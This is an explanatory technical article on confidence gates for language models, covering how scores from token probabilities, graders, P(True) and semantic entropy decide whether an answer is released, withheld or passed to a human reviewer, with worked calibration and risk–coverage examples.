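# Confidence gates for language models: when to answer, when to abstain and when to hand over to a person

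## What is a confidence gate, and what must its score be able to do?

A confidence gate is a rule that decides what happens to an answer a language model has drafted. Each draft receives a confidence score, which should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, it withholds the answer or passes the case on, usually to a person. According to *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), an organisation without a gate can either act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or send every answer to a reviewer, which limits it to as many answers as its reviewers can read.

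Customer support is a typical use. Suppose a retailer's assistant answers questions from the company's own documents, and a customer asks about returning a used kettle. The assistant finds the returns policy and drafts a reply saying that used appliances can be returned within 30 days with a receipt. A scoring step gives the draft 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.85, so the customer sees the reply. The next customer asks the same question about a kettle from an outside seller on the retailer's site. The policy does not cover outside sellers, but the model drafts the 30-day reply anyway. This draft scores 0.48, so the gate blocks it. Depending on how the company has set it up, the system can then abstain, which means giving no answer (for example, by saying "I don't know"), or defer, which means passing the case to a member of staff or a stronger model.

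A model can also abstain by itself. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a small model for making decisions, distinguishes explicit abstention from deferral. In explicit abstention, "I don't know" is one of the model's options, and training determines when the model selects it. The calling program imposes deferral after the model has finished, using a threshold that can be set to any value. A system can use both by accepting "I don't know" when the model selects it and deferring any other answer that scores too low.

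Low confidence is only one reason to withhold an answer. In *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues also include cases where nobody could answer the question as posed, or where the answer would compromise safety, privacy or other human values. They note that model confidence captures these reasons poorly. A retailer that wants its assistant to keep customers' addresses private needs a separate check, however good the confidence score is.

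### Where a score can come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats. After "You can return it within", the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "30" and 0.1 to "14", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

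These probabilities, including the 0.8, measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely the answer is to be right. If the training text contained many 30-day returns policies, the figure will be high whether or not this retailer has one. A correct answer can also be worded in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. Alves and Vermeersch point out that nothing the model computes while writing shows how likely the complete answer is to be right. Any score that combines token probabilities is therefore an estimate, and only tests against known answers can show how accurate it is.

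The other main source is a grader, which much of the literature calls a judge. This is a model, or a separate call to the same model, that scores an answer after it is written. In Alves and Vermeersch's version, the grader receives the source passage, the question and the answer, writes a short reason and then gives a probability that the answer is correct. For the support assistant, a grader could run just a grounding check, which tests only whether the returns policy supports the draft. Developers can also have the answering model state its own confidence as a number (verbalised confidence), or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The gate works the same way with all of these, since it needs only one number per answer.

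### The reject option

The idea is much older than language models. Researchers in pattern recognition, the sorting of inputs such as images into classes, gave their systems a "reject option" for doubtful cases. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between how often a system errs and how often it rejects. The rule is a threshold. Compute the probability of each class given the input, and reject the input if even the likeliest class falls below the threshold. When the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer rejections. (The level of the threshold then follows from the cost of an error relative to the cost of a rejection.)

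*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a remedy. A gate on a language model always faces this problem, because all its scores are estimates.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formalised the reject option as selective classification. Their selective classifier is a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to accept the prediction. They wanted a system that takes an error limit as input, such as 2%, and accepts as many cases as that limit allows. They worked out the extreme case of zero error on noise-free data. If the correct rule belongs to a finite set of candidates, a system can avoid all errors by rejecting every input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree.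 The share it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Linear classifiers form an infinite set, and for them some data distributions force a zero-error system to reject everything, even without noise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to neural networks with a method that lets the user set a desired error level and rejects enough inputs to meet it with high probability. Work on language models has adopted this framework and its vocabulary.

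### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what a gate does. Coverage is the share of all cases it lets through, and selective risk is the error rate among those. For N answers with scores $s_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not, a threshold $\tau$ gives

$$\text{Coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau],\qquad \text{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\,(1-c_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}.$$

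Suppose the support assistant drafts 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. The gate releases 600, and 570 of those are correct. Coverage is 60% and selective risk is 30/600, or 5%, compared with a 20% error rate without the gate. The gate holds back the other 400, which include 170 of the 200 wrong answers but also 230 correct ones that customers do not get straight away. A reviewer would need to correct 42.5% of these 400, about twice the rate in the whole batch. These proportions are realistic for a good score on a favourable task. With the best scorer that Alves and Vermeersch tested, a gate set for 95% accuracy released 62% of answers, and 43% of the rest were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

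Neither number means much without the other. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a gate that releases nothing lets no errors through, but its selective risk is undefined because there are no released answers to divide by. The same paper warns against averaging risk percentages over several test runs. If one run releases 10 answers with 2 wrong and another releases 990 with none wrong, the average of the two risks is 10%, but the error rate across all 1,000 released answers is 0.2%.

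Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers risk. A risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, describes tracing the curve by answering only the most confident fraction of questions, recording the error rate on that fraction, and repeating this for every fraction from small to large.

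### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two quite different senses. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into M bins by score and average the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

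$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in bin m and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean score. Ten bins of equal width are common. The result can depend on where the bin edges fall, so *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) also reports a version with the same number of answers in each bin.

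Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the size of the numbers. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of correct answers that pass the gate against the share of incorrect answers that pass, as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random correct answer, with score $s^{+}$, outscores a random incorrect one, with score $s^{-}$, counting ties as half:

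$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+}=s^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

Three invented scorers for the same 1,000 answers show that a scorer can have one of the two properties without the other. A flat scorer gives every answer 0.8. Since 80% of the answers are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it is useless for gating because any threshold up to 0.8 releases all 1,000 answers, including the 200 errors, and any higher threshold releases none.

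A matched scorer gives 0.95 to the 600 answers that passed the gate above and 0.575 to the other 400. Its ECE is also zero, because 570/600 is 0.95 and 230/400 is 0.575. But a threshold of 0.9 now separates the two groups. A random correct answer is in the upper group with probability 570/800, and a random incorrect one is in the lower group with probability 170/200. The correct answer therefore scores higher 60.6% of the time, and the two tie 35.1% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.78.

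An inflated scorer makes the same split but gives scores of 0.99 and 0.85. Its AUROC is also 0.78, and a threshold of 0.9 releases the same 600 answers. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.275, or 0.134. This causes harm when someone reads the scores as probabilities. Suppose a manager wants to release only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, and so sets the threshold at 0.8. The gate will then release everything, including the 400 answers that scored 0.85, of which only 57.5% are correct.

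Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, make the same point with two answers, one wrong and one right. If both score 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't separate the right answer from the wrong one. If the wrong answer scores 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the scores are badly overconfident. A low ECE reported alone should therefore carry little weight. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a study of factual evidence in model probabilities, interprets ECE only together with measures that reflect discrimination.

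Discrimination matters to an operator because it determines how much human work a system needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which a system reads a patient record and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the system and human reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The study evaluated only one kind of oversight policy, but its result shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a gated system needs, because that depends on whether the gate can find the wrong cases.

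### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-c_i)^2=\text{REL}-\text{RES}+\text{UNC}.$$

The split on the right is due to Murphy (1973). Group the answers by score, so that $n_k$ answers have the score $P_k$ and a share $a_k$ of them are correct, and write $\bar{a}$ for the overall accuracy. Then

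$$\text{REL}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-a_k)^2,\quad \text{RES}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar{a})^2,\quad \text{UNC}=\bar{a}(1-\bar{a}).$$

Reliability (REL) is the calibration error in squared form, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution (RES) measures how much accuracy varies between groups with different scores. It is closely related to discrimination, and a high value is good. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on how often the model is right, so no scorer can change it. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

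| Scorer | Scores given | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.8 to all | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Matched | 0.95 and 0.575 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| Inflated | 0.99 and 0.85 | 0.134 | 0.78 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.157 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more intuitively. Reliability is how much replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score would lower the Brier score. For the inflated scorer, this is 0.157 − 0.126, or 0.031. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score is with those corrected scores than with the overall accuracy as every answer's score, here 0.160 − 0.126, or 0.034. With continuous scores, analysts must first group answers into bins, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

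The total Brier score can hide whether a scorer is useful in a gate. In the table, only the inflated scorer can run a gate, yet its Brier score almost equals the flat scorer's because its calibration error nearly cancels its resolution. The same thing happened with real data in Alves and Vermeersch's tests. Their best scorer, a probe with an AUROC of 0.88, had a Brier score of 0.16, no better than a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. After they corrected its calibration, its Brier score fell to 0.09.

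### What a correction can repair

Such corrections are cheap. A common one is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and replaces each score s with

$$s'=\sigma\bigl(a\cdot\text{logit}(s)+b\bigr),$$

where the logit turns a probability into log-odds and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. As long as a is positive the correction is monotonic: a higher score before is a higher score after. It can therefore change what the numbers mean but never their order. Alves and Vermeersch used it to cut their probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006, and the AUROC stayed exactly where it was. In the invented example, a monotonic correction turns the inflated scorer into the matched one. Nothing of the kind can rescue the flat scorer, since equal scores going in are equal scores coming out. Forecasters have long known this asymmetry. The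 meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability and cannot improve resolution.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) used token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, as the confidence score on 790 questions. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but the AUROC was 0.599, not far above guessing. The Brier score improved only from 0.285 to 0.247, slightly better than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 on any dataset.

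A single monotonic correction of the final score leaves the ranking unchanged, but other corrections can change it. Lamb and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities before combining them into a score for the whole answer. This improved discrimination as well as calibration, because changing the token probabilities can change how the combined scores rank. If scores are too high for one type of question and about right for another, wrong answers of the first type will outrank right answers of the second, and correcting each type separately changes the joint ranking. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a related pattern across 25 clinical conditions. The worse the calibration on patients who had the condition, the less the system gained by rejecting low-confidence cases, and for some conditions rejection made the results worse. The evidence is a correlation,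 but it is a reason to check calibration for each type of case before trusting one threshold for all of them.

A good AUROC does not guarantee that a score will work for a gate either, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a gate with a strict error limit depends only on the highest-scoring answers. With a limit of 3%, the matched scorer releases nothing, because 5% of the answers even in its upper group are wrong. A scorer that could pick out 200 certainly correct answers and gave the other 800 the same score would have an AUROC of only 0.63, but it would release those 200 without error. Four of the real scorers that Alves and Vermeersch compared had the same AUROC of 0.80, yet at a 95% accuracy target they released from 9% to 23% of answers. For this reason, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) treats the error rate at a given coverage and the coverage at a given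 error rate as the measures that matter for abstention.

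## How is a confidence score computed from token probabilities?

If $x$ is the prompt and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the model gives the i-th token the probability

$$p_i=p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Interfaces that report a token's probability give its natural logarithm, the token log-probability. This is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise. Raising e to the log-probability gives the probability back. *Log probabilities*, a guide from the model-hosting company Together AI, shows the start of a reply about things to do in New York. The first token, "New", has a log-probability of −0.396, which is a probability of 0.67. The next token, "York", has a probability of 0.999998, because little else could follow "New" in this reply.

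### Product, mean and minimum

A gate needs one number for the whole answer. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance that the model, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, would write exactly this answer. Adding the log-probabilities and exponentiating gives the same result. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens first gives the geometric mean, which is roughly the probability of a typical token. A stricter score takes only the least likely token:

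$$\text{product}=\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad \text{minimum}=\min_i p_i.$$

Many systems use the mean log-probability of the tokens without exponentiating it, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity, another common measure, is the reciprocal of that geometric mean.

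| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Twenty tokens at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, then ten at 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Eleven tokens at 0.98, one at 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

The three-token answer in the first row has a higher product than the twenty-token answer in the second, but a lower geometric mean. Wherever the threshold is set, a gate that uses the product can't release the long answer without also releasing the short one, and the reverse is true for a gate that uses the mean.

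The product of the token probabilities falls with almost every token, since no factor is greater than 1, so a gate that uses it tends to hold back long answers just because they are long. For this reason, Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024), which discusses scores for financial applications, reports averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them. The last two rows of the table show a different problem with the mean.

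### Which tokens should count

The third row adds a polite closing sentence of ten predictable tokens to the short answer, which raises the geometric mean from 0.88 to 0.96 without making the answer any better or worse. Suppose the twelve tokens in the fourth row are the support assistant's draft about the kettle from an outside seller. Eleven are routine wording, and the other is the "30" in "30 days", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.55. The geometric mean is still 0.93, which would pass a threshold of 0.85.

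The score should cover only the tokens that state the answer. This is easy when the application asks for a short answer in a fixed place, such as a field for the number of days. In free prose, a developer has to write code to find the relevant words, and a support reply may contain several facts, any of which could be wrong. Using the lowest token probability as the score requires no such code and would catch the "30", but it also penalises harmless choices of wording. In Together AI's example, "New" scored 0.67, probably because the reply could have opened in many other ways.

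The score also depends on which mention of a fact is scored. If the draft explains that the policy allows 30 days and then concludes "so you have 30 days", the second "30" will have a probability near 1, just as "York" did after "New". Scoring only the conclusion would measure whether the model copied its own explanation correctly.

### Scoring a label

Much of this trouble disappears when the answer is one of a few fixed labels, such as A, B, C or D, because a single token carries it. The usual score is the label's share of the probability that all the labels receive together:

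$$s(A)=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)+p(C)+p(D)}.$$

Suppose the model gives the answer labels A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. The remaining 0.18 goes to tokens that are not labels, such as "The". The score for A is its share of the labels' total probability, 0.60/0.82, or 0.73. That total is also worth checking. If the four labels received only 0.01 between them and A had 0.006 of that, A would still score 0.60, although the model would almost certainly have produced a token that is not a label.

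The Google tutorial *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 and "Positive" −4.8219, so "Neutral" is about 120 times as likely. The tutorial describes two rules for a gate. One accepts a label if its probability exceeds a set level, such as 90%. The other sends the case to a person if the log-probabilities of the top two labels are too close.

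Together AI's guide applies the first rule to sorting emails into work, personal, spam and other. A small model classifies the email, and if the label's first token has a probability below 0.85, the program can repeat the request on a larger model. Checking only the first token works as long as each label starts with a different token. The guide also warns that a probability of 0.7 from one family of models does not mean the same as 0.7 from another, so a developer who changes models has to set the threshold again.

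### A test on customer-support answers

The payroll software company Gusto tested the mean log-probability on free-text replies from an assistant that answers customers' questions using internal documentation. According to ZenML's *Using Token Log-Probabilities to Detect and Filter LLM Hallucinations in Customer Support* (2024), a summary of Gusto's article, the company took the method from machine translation research, where low values had proved a good sign of invented output. Gusto ran 1,000 support questions through the assistant and had support experts label the replies as good or bad. The experts judged 76% of replies good in the group with the highest mean log-probabilities, compared with 45% in the group with the lowest.

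Low-scoring replies tended to be vague and were more likely to contain invented material or fail to follow instructions in the prompt, such as the instruction to include sources. The experts' labels therefore covered general quality as well as factual accuracy.

Gusto proposed using the score to reject weak replies, pass them to a human expert or ask the customer for more information. ZenML gives no results from a live filter, and the test suggests that a filter alone would have been of limited use. Even in the top group, nearly a quarter of the replies were bad, so a company that wanted 95% accuracy would have needed a cut-off well inside that group, if one existed. Gusto also found that changing the prompt shifted the whole distribution of scores, so a threshold chosen for one prompt may let through too many replies or too few after an edit.

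### A likely wording and a true answer

Even a score computed only from the right tokens measures how probable the wording is. Pistotti, Witbrock and colleagues measured the perplexity of a multilingual translation model in *The Benefits of Being Uncertain*. The model consistently gave higher probability to its own translations, which were often literal, than to varied, high-quality translations by people. A gate that chose between the two by perplexity would have picked the model's version.

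Mean log-probability also needs caution when answers are drawn from documents, because a passage in the prompt makes its own words more predictable whether or not it applies to the question. Dong suggests using the mean to score how well the documents support an answer, based on a demonstration with a fictional knowledge base in which the mean was highest when the system had retrieved relevant text. But the retailer's returns policy would raise the probability of "30 days" even for the outside seller's kettle, and the gate has to stop that answer.

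Two families of methods try to measure confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. One asks the model about its answer, and the other compares several answers to the same question.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The program ignores what the model writes next and reads the probabilities of the two options:

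$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”})+p(\text{“False”})}.$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.62 and "False" 0.31, the score is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31), or 0.67. The original answer can be any length, since the score comes from a single token in the second call. That call requires little output, but the model must process the question, the answer and any source documents again. Kadavath and colleagues also found that the score improved when the prompt first listed several other answers the model had produced to the same question.

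P(True) applies the label score described above to a question about correctness. It is the probability that the model's next token after this prompt is "True", so a model that tends to approve of whatever it reads will give its own mistakes high scores. P(True) is also a simple kind of grader, because it needs a second call to score a finished answer.

### Agreement between sampled answers

The other approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the texts directly does not work, since "30 days", "thirty days" and "up to 30 days after purchase" are different strings with one meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) addresses this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

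The method first draws several answers at random, for example ten. A language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Next, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives each group $C_k$ a probability $P(C_k)$. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

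$$\text{SE}=-\sum_k P(C_k)\ln P(C_k).$$

Farquhar and colleagues also give a version that needs no log-probabilities. It uses the share of sampled answers in each group as that group's probability. Suppose six of ten drafts about the kettle give 30 days, three give 14 days and one says that returns are impossible. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "30 days" would also produce 2.30. Low entropy means high confidence, so a gate releases the answer if the entropy is below a limit.

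Semantic entropy gives a question a single score, whichever draft is sent. It would still be 0.90 if the assistant sent the one draft that ruled out returns. A gate can instead score each draft by the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.6 for "30 days" and 0.1 for "no returns".

Neither score can detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method at arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned from thousands of other shops that returns take 30 days, all ten samples may give that figure, and the entropy will then be 0 even if this retailer's policy is different.

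Sampling is also expensive. OpenAI's API *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Sol's September 2026 price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 40-token answer, 1,000 questions cost $4.40 if the model answers each once and $44 if it answers each ten times, though discounts for repeated prompts reduce the $44. Comparing the answers' meanings adds more calls. If the program checks each new answer against one member of every existing group, in both directions, ten answers need 18 checks when they all agree and up to 90 when they all differ. The samples can be generated in parallel, but the comparisons can only start afterwards.

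Some providers also make sampling less convenient. Google tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove requests for more than one candidate answer, along with the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. Anthropic lets developers call Claude models with software written for OpenAI's, but allows only one answer per request when they do so (*OpenAI SDK compatibility*). Developers can still send the same request ten times, but they can no longer adjust the temperature on Gemini 4 or on Claude models from version 4.7 onwards.

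### Who can still get log-probabilities?

All these scores need log-probabilities, except the version of sampled agreement that counts answers. The leading companies have withdrawn much of the access to log-probabilities.

OpenAI provides log-probabilities only when the model does not reason before it answers. A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not have that setting, so they cannot return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, which implies that they still return log-probabilities with reasoning off.

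Token probabilities are harder to interpret for a reasoning model. The model has often reached its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final response, so the preceding text makes the answer's tokens likely, just as "New" makes "York" likely.

Even with reasoning off, log-probabilities have not always been available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models and could usually get the log-probability of the token the model had chosen. Requests for two or more of the likeliest tokens at each position caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and, in some of the tests, on GPT-5.4. The chosen tokens' log-probabilities are enough to compute a mean, but a normalised label score also needs the probabilities of the rival labels. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log-probabilities came back empty when the request forced the answer into a fixed format,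 which is how many applications obtain a clean label.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, with a tutorial by Dong. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting that returns between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token, but the available parameters differ between models. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* report losing access on the Gemini 2.5 series without an announcement. Others report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probabilities worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began returning an error.

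In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked Google whether the lack of logprobs was a bug or a decision. The reply, from August 2026, was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply does not cover Gemini 4.

Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts requests for log-probabilities from any Claude model, but ignores them and returns an empty field. A developer who connects an existing gate to Claude may not notice, because the program receives a normal answer and no error message. The gate should treat a missing score as a failure and withhold the answer.

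Open-weight models are the most dependable source of token probabilities, because anyone who runs one on their own hardware can read the full set at every step, and no provider can withdraw that access. Together AI also returns log-probabilities for hosted models, and its examples use Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off. An open-weight model can also score a closed model's answer by processing the finished text and computing the probability of each token. The score then reflects the open model's probabilities, which may differ from the closed model's if the two models learned different things.

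## Do token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones?

The first large tests were encouraging. In the 2022 paper that introduced P(True), Kadavath and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Base models have learned only to predict the next token of existing text. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the option's score was the probability of its letter. The largest models were well calibrated across many subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

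The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A retailer's assistant that picks between "30 days", "14 days" and "the policy does not say" could have the same problem with the kettle from an outside seller, where the last option is correct. On true/false questions, the largest model was also overconfident at the extreme scores that a strict gate depends on.

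Few products use a base model as it is. Developers first post-train it, usually starting with instruction tuning, or training on example requests with good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to write responses that people rate highly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, but its calibration got worse. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), examines what happens to the scores when calibration worsens.

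Label probabilities from that period could still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

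*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

The paper attributes the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that 70% of texts answer a question with A and 30% with B, and that the model gives A a probability of p. Base training and instruction tuning both minimise the average negative log-probability of the text, which here is

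$$L(p)=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p).$$

This is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the frequency. Now suppose that training instead gives one point whenever the model's answer is the one a rater prefers, and that raters prefer A 70% of the time. The average reward is

$$R(p)=0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p,$$

which keeps rising until p = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, although A is no more certain than before. Real preference training is more complicated and often penalises large departures from the starting model, but the pull is in the same direction.

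Müller and colleagues looked for this effect in up to 20 open-weight models, using four sets of four-option questions and the normalised label score. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not that letter was correct, which the researchers call polarisation. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on calculation and graduate-level science than on factual recall.

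Like the flat scorer described earlier, a model with polarised scores can still have a low ECE. One that gives every answer 0.99 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02.

Results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, differed by provider. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the final letter then had a probability close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models compared several options, and their probabilities stayed spread across the answer letters. Their calibration mostly matched or exceeded that of base models, but their reasoning was much longer.

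Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the split, but the providers don't disclose enough to check. The pattern also comes from only six reasoning models, and the Magistral result is doubtful because that model rarely finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off and appended a sentence telling it to choose a letter.

### What temperature and Platt scaling can repair

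Kadavath and colleagues also tested an RLHF model. It looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed it on three different test sets. The adjustment was temperature scaling. At each step a model computes a raw score $z_j$ for every token j, and a temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}.$$

A temperature (T) above 1 flattens the distribution. The researchers used T = 2.5. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 at T = 1, the top option's probability falls to 0.65 at T = 2.5.

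With two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Without b, no temperature can bring a score of 0.9 below 0.5, even if answers with that score are right only 40% of the time. Platt scaling can make that correction. It also needs only the final score of each answer, while temperature scaling needs the probabilities of the alternatives at each step.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers to different questions. Take one question with probabilities of 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, and another with 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01. At T = 1, the top answer to the first question scores higher. At T = 2.5, it scores 0.35 and the top answer to the second scores 0.42. This is one way rescaling token probabilities can improve discrimination. Rescaling did improve it for Lamb and colleagues, who found that one temperature for the whole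 model worked better than a small network that set a separate temperature for each token. They argue that the network's extra flexibility is wasted on filler words, which carry no meaning.

Müller and colleagues doubt that any such correction can help a polarised model. They think the differences between its extreme scores are mostly noise, so stretching them recovers nothing. Their evidence is weaker on this point than on calibration, because they chose not to judge the scores by AUROC. Scores of 0.9990 and 0.9999 look identical on a calibration plot but differ by a factor of ten in odds, and a temperature can separate them. Each model has to be tested to see whether the higher score means an answer is more likely to be right. The RLHF model in the 2022 study clearly kept some useful differences, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that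 a temperature can't undo.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error from the token-entropy scores but left their Brier score at 0.247. The model was right on 54.6% of the questions, so giving every answer a score of 0.546 would have produced almost the same Brier score, 0.546 × 0.454, or 0.248. Platt scaling had moved nearly all the scores close to the overall accuracy, so they gave almost no indication of whether a particular answer was right.

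### Long answers and repeated samples

To test longer answers, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses, ten per prompt, from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on questions from seven science and mathematics datasets. For multiple-choice questions, they asked the model to reason about whether each option was correct, using a separate prompt for each. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. They computed four kinds of confidence score for each response.

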